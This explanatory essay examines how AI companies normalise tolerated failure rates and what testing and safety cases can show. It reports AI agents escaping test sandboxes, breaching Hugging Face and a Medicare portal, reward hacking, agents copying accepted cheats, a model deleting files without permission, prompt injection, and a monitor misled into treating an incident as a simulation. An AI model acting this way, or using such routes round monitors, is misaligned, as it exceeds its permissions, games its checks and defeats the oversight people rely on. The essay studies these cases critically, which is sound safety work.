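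Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 per flight among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. The 24 flights before the Challenger accident gave little evidence about which was right. A run of 24 safe flights had about a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was nearly certain if the managers were. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before those flights should have given the managers' figure a probability of only 56% afterward.

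Survival is still some evidence of safety. The 24 safe flights would have ruled out a risk of one in five per flight, because a run that long would then happen only about once in 200 tries. But a safe record is weak evidence about risks that are small per attempt and unacceptable in total, which are the ones that matter for a zero-catastrophe target.

### Near misses that look like successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University ran experiments on why people are too reassured when they survive a risk. In one experiment, students, NASA staff and space contractors assessed a fictional manager who, short of time, had skipped a review and not investigated a possible design flaw. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the spacecraft worked. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the mission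 survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and much lower after the failure.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on with a severe storm in the forecast. Everyone received the same odds that a storm would wreck the rover, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with about 13% of the others.

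Participants in the experiment already knew the odds, so the earlier escapes gave them no good reason to feel safer. The same reaction could be reasonable in real engineers, who seldom know the odds and should learn from experience. A rover that keeps surviving storms may be tougher than its designers thought.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people's reactions to a near miss depend on how it is described. People who hear that a storm left their house undamaged tend to relax, while people who also hear how close it came to doing serious damage become more careful. An AI company can likewise record the same event as "the monitor caught it" or as "every safeguard except the monitor failed", and its staff will probably react differently to each description.

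### Prompt injection

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions for an AI agent. He argued that no language model reliably follows its proper instructions, especially under attack, yet companies increasingly let its output trigger consequential actions. Because most of these actions go well, companies lower their guard or stop requiring human approval. The programmer Simon Willison shared the argument and, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), asked whether anyone would care about the problem until an attack caused spectacular economic harm.

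Companies knowingly tolerate AI agents' vulnerability to attack, but attackers may exploit it more often than anyone notices, since a victim whose agent leaks a document may never learn why. The comparison with NASA is incomplete because some developers, including Anthropic, measure how often such attacks succeed and have reduced the rate. Deviance becomes normal if companies then use the lower rate to justify giving agents more access with less supervision, until the total danger returns to its earlier level.

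### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test of their cybersecurity skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched other companies' computers for the test answers.

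In late May a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their staff closed one loophole and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board. The tests resumed, and within days the agents had built another board.

Before the incident, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, was normal at OpenAI. The company knew about the problem and invested in finding and patching these exploits, but when it later examined a training run behind the main model involved, it found that complex cheating had increased and that training had reinforced it. It was also normal for OpenAI to run these tests without the monitors that covered much of its other work. OpenAI calculated that its current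 monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Vaughan's account fits only part of this. NASA's engineers formally reviewed the burnt rings and accepted them, but nobody at OpenAI did that with the message board. The people who could have stopped the tests did not receive the warning. Her account better fits OpenAI's decision not to disclose that agents had also made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* recounted that OpenAI made this choice because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". NASA similarly tended to accept damage because it had seen such damage before.

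OpenAI conceded that it needed standards for disclosure. In September 2026 it published a voluntary reporting policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six cases, and by mid-October it had published 19. Most of the 19 dated from May or June, but OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, which OpenAI classed as critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had denied it access. The automated grader that should have enforced the standard marked some of the model's responses correct, so it sometimes rewarded the breach. In another, a model spent someone else's cryptocurrency, reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned it.

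An OpenAI agent also broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, as far as anyone then knew, the agent had not reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He was angrier that OpenAI took months to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). A company's record of a failure doesn't help a government protect its citizens if the company doesn't share it.

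OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such work. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also paused some training, which set back its research. These steps suggest that it has not accepted such failures as routine. In July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment and explaining why, but wrote that "we have become numb to all this," complaining that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when this causes a practical problem.

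### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic searched its own records that summer and found four incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. An early search of about 141,000 records found three of the incidents. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only after identifying more records in August.

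The open connection had gone unnoticed, but Anthropic had tolerated milder forms of the same behaviour. Its reports on earlier models had already described recklessness in pursuit of a task and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also ran these exercises without the safeguards on its released products, as is standard for such tests.

In one of the four cases, an internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. Anthropic reran the episode from various points, and the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the model's stopping "may have been a lucky outcome". Few companies test whether a near miss was luck, and without the reruns this one might have been taken as proof that the model could be relied on to behave well.

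Anthropic has since added live monitors and new tests, set stricter rules for partners, and given METR wide access to investigate. It also retracted its first description of the events, which called them closer to operational failures, and now calls them misalignment, which is the opposite of normalizing them. Normalization is still a risk, however. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic calls the newer rate concerning, but anyone who uses 80% as the baseline will see 30% as good progress, even though nobody would have proposed it as a standard a year earlier.

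### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of what would have been blocked, so nothing could trigger an alert.

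This fault was hidden, and nobody appears to have knowingly accepted it. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company relied on vendors to vet the contractors, but it now admits that many of those vendors could not have screened out even a less capable attacker.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models to search every message people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is good news, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous the gap was. If one contractor in 100,000 would have sought help with a weapon (an invented figure), there would still be a 61% chance of finding no such person among 50,000 contractors.

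Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar faults existed elsewhere without its knowledge, and it retroactively raised its February risk rating.

### Agents that copy accepted cheating

AI agents can also base their standards on what others do without being punished. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, Harvard Business School, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would be checked by a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish.

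Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Some cheated before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

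The resemblance to NASA is strongest here. Once NASA had officially accepted a violation, that violation became a precedent, and later warnings had much less effect, as Thiokol's engineers found the night before the Challenger launch.

The parallel is weak in other respects. Vaughan's engineers believed they were following the rules, whereas these agents broke an explicit one. Seeing the cheat also showed agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test, so some may have copied the method without taking it as permission. Organisations pass their norms on to new staff, but the agents' habit mostly didn't carry over to a new conversation. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

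Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work. But something similar happened during the Hugging Face incident, when an agent that had hesitated over an unauthorised step went ahead after another agent approved it.

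### How aviation logs failures without excusing them

Tolerating a rate of failure does not have to lower the standard. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines.

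The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has run the system since 1976 and removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension. It can still record the violation, and the protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate breaches. Straying from an assigned altitude therefore remains a violation, however many pilots report doing it.

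The system has collected around two million reports. Because they are voluntary, they can't show how often mistakes happen, but they reveal patterns that a single airline could not see.

Even good incident records don't prevent accidents if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found that, on 15,214 occasions in just over three years, helicopters and airliners there had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases they were much closer. The FAA had access to the data, but the helicopter route had stayed open.

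AI companies have adopted part of aviation's model by publishing their failures, but the company that reports an incident usually also decides whether it was serious and profits from continuing. Aviation divides these three roles among different bodies. METR's investigation of Anthropic is closer to the aviation model. Most incident reporting by AI companies is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the incidents at OpenAI.

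### Six tests for a tolerated rate

The cases above suggest six questions to ask about any failure rate that a company has decided to tolerate. If any answer is yes, there may be tail risk that the rate doesn't reflect, so a low or falling rate is not enough reassurance.

1. Did luck, more than design, limit the harm?
2. Does the barrier that failed also guard against a catastrophe?
3. Can many failures happen at once, from a common cause?
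4. Is the system becoming more capable, or is its use growing?
5. Could many failures escape detection?
6. Did somebody relax the limit after a breach?

The table gives typical answers for three familiar kinds of AI failure.

| Test | False answers | Jailbreaks | Agents exceeding permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Shared barrier | Rarely | Yes, for dangerous topics | Yes |
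| Common cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growth | Mainly in use | Both | Both |
| Poor detection | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Moved limit | Seldom any limit to move | Possibly | Disputed |

False answers are the safest failures to tolerate. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, the barrier that failed is not one that prevents catastrophes, and the reader can look the date up. The main concern is common-cause failure, since one model may give millions of people the same wrong answer. If doctors came to rely on it for doses without checking, the number of patients harmed by a single error would depend only on luck. A hospital should therefore not adopt the error rate that a student would accept.

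The harm a jailbreak does depends on the topic. A user who tricks a model into writing a rude poem has done little harm, but the same trick might defeat the model's refusal to help with a weapon. Past jailbreaks may have been harmless only because the people who succeeded were curious or testing the system. A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will generally work on the others, so a success rate of one in 1,000 can rise sharply for anyone who copies a published prompt. Successful jailbreaks are hard to detect because the user has no reason to complain. The harm they could do also grows with the model's abilities.

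The sixth question needs care because a limit may be wrong, and a company should be able to correct it. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that rules nobody can ever loosen will never be strict in the first place, but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially in response to a pending event. Anthropic's trigger for new biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's models may already give significant help but do not meet the new definition. The narrower wording may describe the danger better, but a company that changes a limit as its models approach it should publish its reasons and show what the old limit would have required.

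Agents that exceed their permissions are the worst case. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes developers' reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and whole databases without permission. A separate back-up that the agent cannot reach limits the harm by design, but if the agent happens to delete a folder that somebody copied the day before, only luck has limited it. The permission checks, isolation and monitoring that failed in the 2026 incidents would also have to contain an AI system trying to escape human control.

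Those barriers can fail together. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the company's worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole episode as a simulation. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the company's monitor can miss problems and recommends that a person approve consequential actions.

Incomplete detection also makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose agents exceed their permissions 200 times a year, and a company detects half of these cases and reports 100. If better monitoring raises detection to 90%, the company will report 180 the next year even though the actual number hasn't changed. A company that had promised to stay below 150 would have a reason to regret improving its monitoring, or to redefine what counts as a breach.

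OpenAI already faces a dispute of this kind. Its safety framework sets a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and after the Hugging Face incident one expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached it. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, and promised a technical report. The limit was worded vaguely enough to argue either way, so OpenAI could have claimed that the models were below it without changing it.

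## What testing and safety cases can show about rare catastrophes

Most claims that a catastrophe is very unlikely begin with a clean record, which a company can cite even if its limits are vague. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the record's length, and a clean record would have to be very long to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

### The rule of three

Suppose every task has the same chance p of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

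(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a company that completes n tasks without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger showed only that the risk was below about 12% per flight. If one failure occurs in n tasks, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

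The table applies the rule to the agent service described earlier, which performs a billion tasks a year.

| Claim | Clean tasks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm in under 1 task per 100,000 | 300,000 | Under 3 hours |
| Catastrophe in under 1 task per billion | 3 billion | 3 years |
| Catastrophe in under 1 task per 10 billion | 30 billion | 30 years |
| Under a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year | 3 million billion | 3 million years |

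The three million years in the last row would be the same for a busier service, because more customers produce clean tasks faster but also expose the public to more tasks each year. The company could instead test its agent in isolation, but to support the claim within a year, it would have to run three million times as many test tasks as its service handles annually.

### Why more testing does not solve the problem

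Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied similar arithmetic to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours is equivalent to one failure in about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a single computer would need about 342,000 years of testing without a failure to show that it met this limit, and 1,000 computers tested in parallel would need 342 years.

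Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts, neither of which removes the need for very long testing. One is to track how a program's failure rate falls as engineers repair its faults, and extend the trend. At very low rates, however, each remaining fault takes so long to appear that nobody can observe the trend. The other is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote, which would make failures extremely rare if the versions failed independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests in 1986, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring a single very reliable program.

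The long service of some aircraft systems suggests that engineers can build software that good, but Butler and Finelli argued that tests cannot establish in advance that they have done so.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. If every failure rate λ (lambda) seems equally plausible at first, then after t hours without failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours at that rate is also e^(−λt), and averaging this chance over all the rates, weighted by their plausibility, gives exactly one half.

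A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore support a modest forecast about the next thousand hours but provide very little evidence about the next billion. An assessor who wants to claim more must have had strong reasons to trust the system before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible reasons such as experience with similar products, good engineering practice and mathematical proof. They thought these could add some confidence, but not enough to justify a figure like one in a billion.

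### New models and new uses

The rule of three also assumes that the system and its work stay the same. If the agent company replaces its model every three months, each model performs only 250 million tasks. A quarter without failures shows that the model's failure rate is below about one in 83 million, which would still allow three failures in the next quarter. By then the company will be running a different model, to which the result may not apply.

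A good record can become weaker evidence of safety when software is put to a new use, even if nobody changes the software. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused navigation software that had a good record on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, the new rocket's greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for the program to store. The back-up computer ran the same software and failed for the same reason, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

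The way an AI agent is used can change more easily than the way a rocket is used, because a customer can connect the agent to a new database in an afternoon. The old record is still some evidence, since a new model usually resembles the one before it. How much weight to give that resemblance is debatable and can't be calculated with the rule of three.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

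Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to get more information out of each test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that looks safe after one try may draw a dangerous answer once in a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by repeating the query many times or, for a particular dangerous text, by calculating word by word the probability that the model would produce that text.

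A pass-or-fail test records only that 1,000 queries produced no dangerous answer. Elicitation probabilities also show how close each query came to producing one. The method takes the most dangerous queries in the sample and uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be.

In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from −8 to −6. The forecast extends this pattern, so each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by another quarter, to −4.5, −3.4 and then −2.5. A model that never misbehaved in 1,000 tests could therefore be expected to meet, among a million queries, one with an elicitation probability of about 10⁻²·⁵, which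 it would answer dangerously about once in every 340 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours that included giving out dangerous chemical information and seeking power. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test had used, and in one set of tests 86% of them fell within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is accurate enough for a developer to learn before release that a rare behaviour will become common at scale.

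The method goes beyond the rule of three only by adding assumptions. Real queries must resemble the test queries, which they won't if attackers search for weaknesses or customers find new uses. The pattern among the worst queries must continue beyond the sample. Going from 1,000 test queries to the agent service's billion tasks would be a millionfold extrapolation, far beyond what Jones and colleagues checked. Researchers must also know which behaviour to look for, and the model must behave in tests as it does elsewhere. Even an accurate forecast gives only the frequency of dangerous answers, and somebody still has to work out how often such an answer would lead to a catastrophe.

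### How a safety case works

Since testing alone is not enough, engineers combine it with reasons for expecting a system to be safe. A safety case sets out those reasons so that other people can check them. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence for those claims, and arguments explaining why the evidence is sufficient. For example, the agent company might claim that no refund can exceed $10. Its argument is that the payment system rejects larger refunds and that the agent cannot alter the payment system. Its evidence is the payment system's settings, the results of attempts to exceed the limit, and the list of accounts that can change it. This claim supports a broader claim about how much money the agent can lose in a day,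 and so on up to a top claim about the whole service.

For a tolerable rate, the top claim might read, "Over the next year, on the kinds of task it does now, the agent will cause minor harm in at most one in 100,000 tasks." For a zero-catastrophe target, it might read, "We have found and blocked every credible way for the agent to cause this kind of catastrophe, and the remaining chance is below one in a million per year."

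| The company must show | Tolerable rate | Zero-catastrophe target |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A definition that staff can apply to each event | A list of routes to catastrophe with nothing important missing |
| How likely it is | Counts from a representative sample | Reasons why each route is blocked, since there are no events to count |
| What may be hidden | An estimate of the share of incidents that staff miss | Safeguards that would work against failures nobody has seen |
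| What happens after a change | A new measurement | A new argument before the change takes effect |

A company can support a claim about its incident rate largely with data. If it checks ten million tasks carefully and finds 100 incidents, it knows the rate to within about 20%. A claim about rare catastrophes depends on a chain of reasoning, and a long chain can be weak even if every step looks strong. If a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

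A flaw in the argument can also matter more than the figure the argument produces. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which examined claims that a particle accelerator could not destroy the Earth. The total probability of a catastrophe is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

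In an invented example, a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the risk is one in 100. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the stated risk. A real mistake of this kind occurred in 1954, when the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no part in the reaction. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected.

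A company therefore gains little by refining its estimate of a catastrophe's probability from one in a million to one in a billion, and more by having someone else check the estimate for mistakes.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case, completed in 2005, should have identified this danger.

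BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the ministry accepted the work without realising this. BAE had listed the fire hazard but misjudged how likely it was.

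Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed it was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. But the air force had added mid-air refuelling in a hurry during the Falklands War of 1982, so the flight record from before then did not cover the use that contributed to the accident.

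He recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind their writers to look for risks. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who had tested the 27 programs, later made the related criticism that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe.

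Safety cases can still be useful despite these failures, since a ministry that had read the Nimrod case closely could have seen the unresolved hazards. But people who knew only that the case existed took false comfort from it.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the method to AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). They describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

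- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause one despite the safeguards, but it would not try.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

Inability arguments are the easiest to test, but they stop holding as models improve. Safety cases then have to rely more on control, and later on trustworthiness, which nobody yet knows how to measure well. To counter the bias that Leveson described, Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a case that the system is dangerous.

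The UK AI Security Institute has helped write worked examples of safety cases. In a 2024 template led by Arthur Goemans and Marie Buhl, the top claim is that a model does not give attackers dangerous help with hacking. The developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model, chooses tasks that stand in for each, and shows that the model fails them even when skilled testers try to get its best performance. But the list may be incomplete, the tasks may be harder or easier than real attacks, and the testers may not try hard enough.

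*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) deals with an agent that works inside an AI company and might leak confidential data. In a test, a team of people takes the agent's side and tries to defeat the safeguards. If the team fails, the company can conclude that the agent would probably fail too, provided that the team was at least as capable an opponent as the agent and that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test. This argument doesn't depend on the agent having good intentions, but the company must know how capable the agent is, which is becoming harder to establish. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that its most concrete tests of ability "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

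### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public attempt to argue that the catastrophic risk from a working AI system is low. The series began in October 2025 with a trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot's top claim was that two Claude models posed no "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The claim does not give a number for how large a risk or contribution would count as significant.

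The first full edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered four dangers. Anthropic gave a rating of "very low but not negligible" to the risk of sabotage by its own models and to the risk that they would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new kinds of weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

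The rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against what people intend, has risen over time. The early reports called this danger sabotage. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave the rating between the two full editions.

| Date | Main models | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
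| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic does not attach probabilities to risk ratings such as "low", so nobody can check them against a limit such as one in a million per year. Two readers could both accept "low" while imagining risks that differ a thousandfold. The ratings can still show whether risk is rising or falling, as long as Anthropic uses the words consistently.

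### How the August report divides the harm

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) organises its case around an estimate of expected catastrophic harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, including undermining safety research, planting flaws that help future models, running outside human control and interfering with decisions at other AI companies or in governments. It divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds. An unknown kind may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones.

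For each kind, the expected harm is

chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The table gives Anthropic's judgment of each factor.

| Misalignment | Chance it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm, combining both factors | (combined) | Low |

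Anthropic treats known misbehaviour much as a regulator treats incidents within a tolerable rate. It has seen models cheat on tasks and take reckless shortcuts, and it expects to see more. It argues that these models were trying too hard to finish a task, and that such behaviour is unlikely to become catastrophic. Most of its argument concerns kinds of misalignment that nobody has seen.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose known misbehaviour is certain to exist, would have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and gets past the safeguards one time in ten. It contributes a risk of one in 100,000. Suppose unknown, pervasive misalignment has only a one-in-1,000 chance of existing, but would have a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing stopped it and get past the safeguards half the time. It contributes five in 100,000. If the context-dependent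 kind adds two more, the total risk is eight in 100,000.

In this example, halving known misbehaviour would reduce the total risk by only about 6%. If the company instead learned that the chance of unknown, pervasive misalignment was one in 100, the total risk would rise more than sixfold, even though the incident rate had not changed.

The formula cannot produce a real estimate because nobody can measure most of its factors. Zvi Mowshowitz calls it an accounting identity, which is true by definition but may not be useful. Critics can at least use it to identify exactly which judgment they dispute.

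To complete the total, Anthropic also claims that the eight routes cover the danger well enough and that the risk from deliberately caused misalignment is low. Mowshowitz disputes the first claim. A company can list eight dangers and explain how it handles each without showing that it could handle a ninth. A fairer test would use a list written by people who had no part in designing the safeguards. He adds that Anthropic's analysis leaves out honest mistakes, while much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a side effect of agents pursuing test scores. The February edition had explicitly included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations.

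### Why "very low" became "low"

In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed its decision to raise the rating to increased uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, not to the discovery of a new route to catastrophe. The August report says that its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low".

Mowshowitz found that remark hard to accept, because Anthropic rates deliberately caused misalignment, which is one part of the total, as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. His own rating would be closer to "medium". He also noted that Anthropic had retroactively raised its February rating for weapons after finding that its filters had been off on contractors' platforms, which made him wonder what else the February edition had got wrong.

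The decision to raise the rating was sound, whatever the new level should be called. None of the incidents came close to catastrophe, so they barely changed the estimate of harm from known misbehaviour. But they raised the probability that the safety case contained a mistake, and by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, a small increase in that probability can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

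### Would anyone have noticed?

Most of Anthropic's other claims depend on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs. If that is true, someone would probably have noticed serious misalignment by now, so the fact that nobody has is evidence that it does not exist. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, which makes it what engineers call a common cause of failure for the whole argument.

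Finding no warning signs is weak evidence of safety if the developer was unlikely to notice them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessor initially puts the chance that a model is seriously misaligned at 1%. If the developer would notice such misalignment 90% of the time and sees none, the chance falls to 0.1%. If the developer would notice it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.8%. The most worrying models would also be the best at avoiding notice, so developers cannot assume that a method that catches clumsy misbehaviour would also catch well-hidden misbehaviour.

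Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system in January 2026, an incident that Anthropic's first search missed. The February risk report focused on the same model, and Anthropic rated the model's sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" before it knew about the break-in.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than a record nobody has searched, but the search could still have missed incidents. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so the result does not rule out a miss rate of nearly half.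 Anthropic also designed the search after learning what the four incidents looked like, and a model from the same family did the reviewing.

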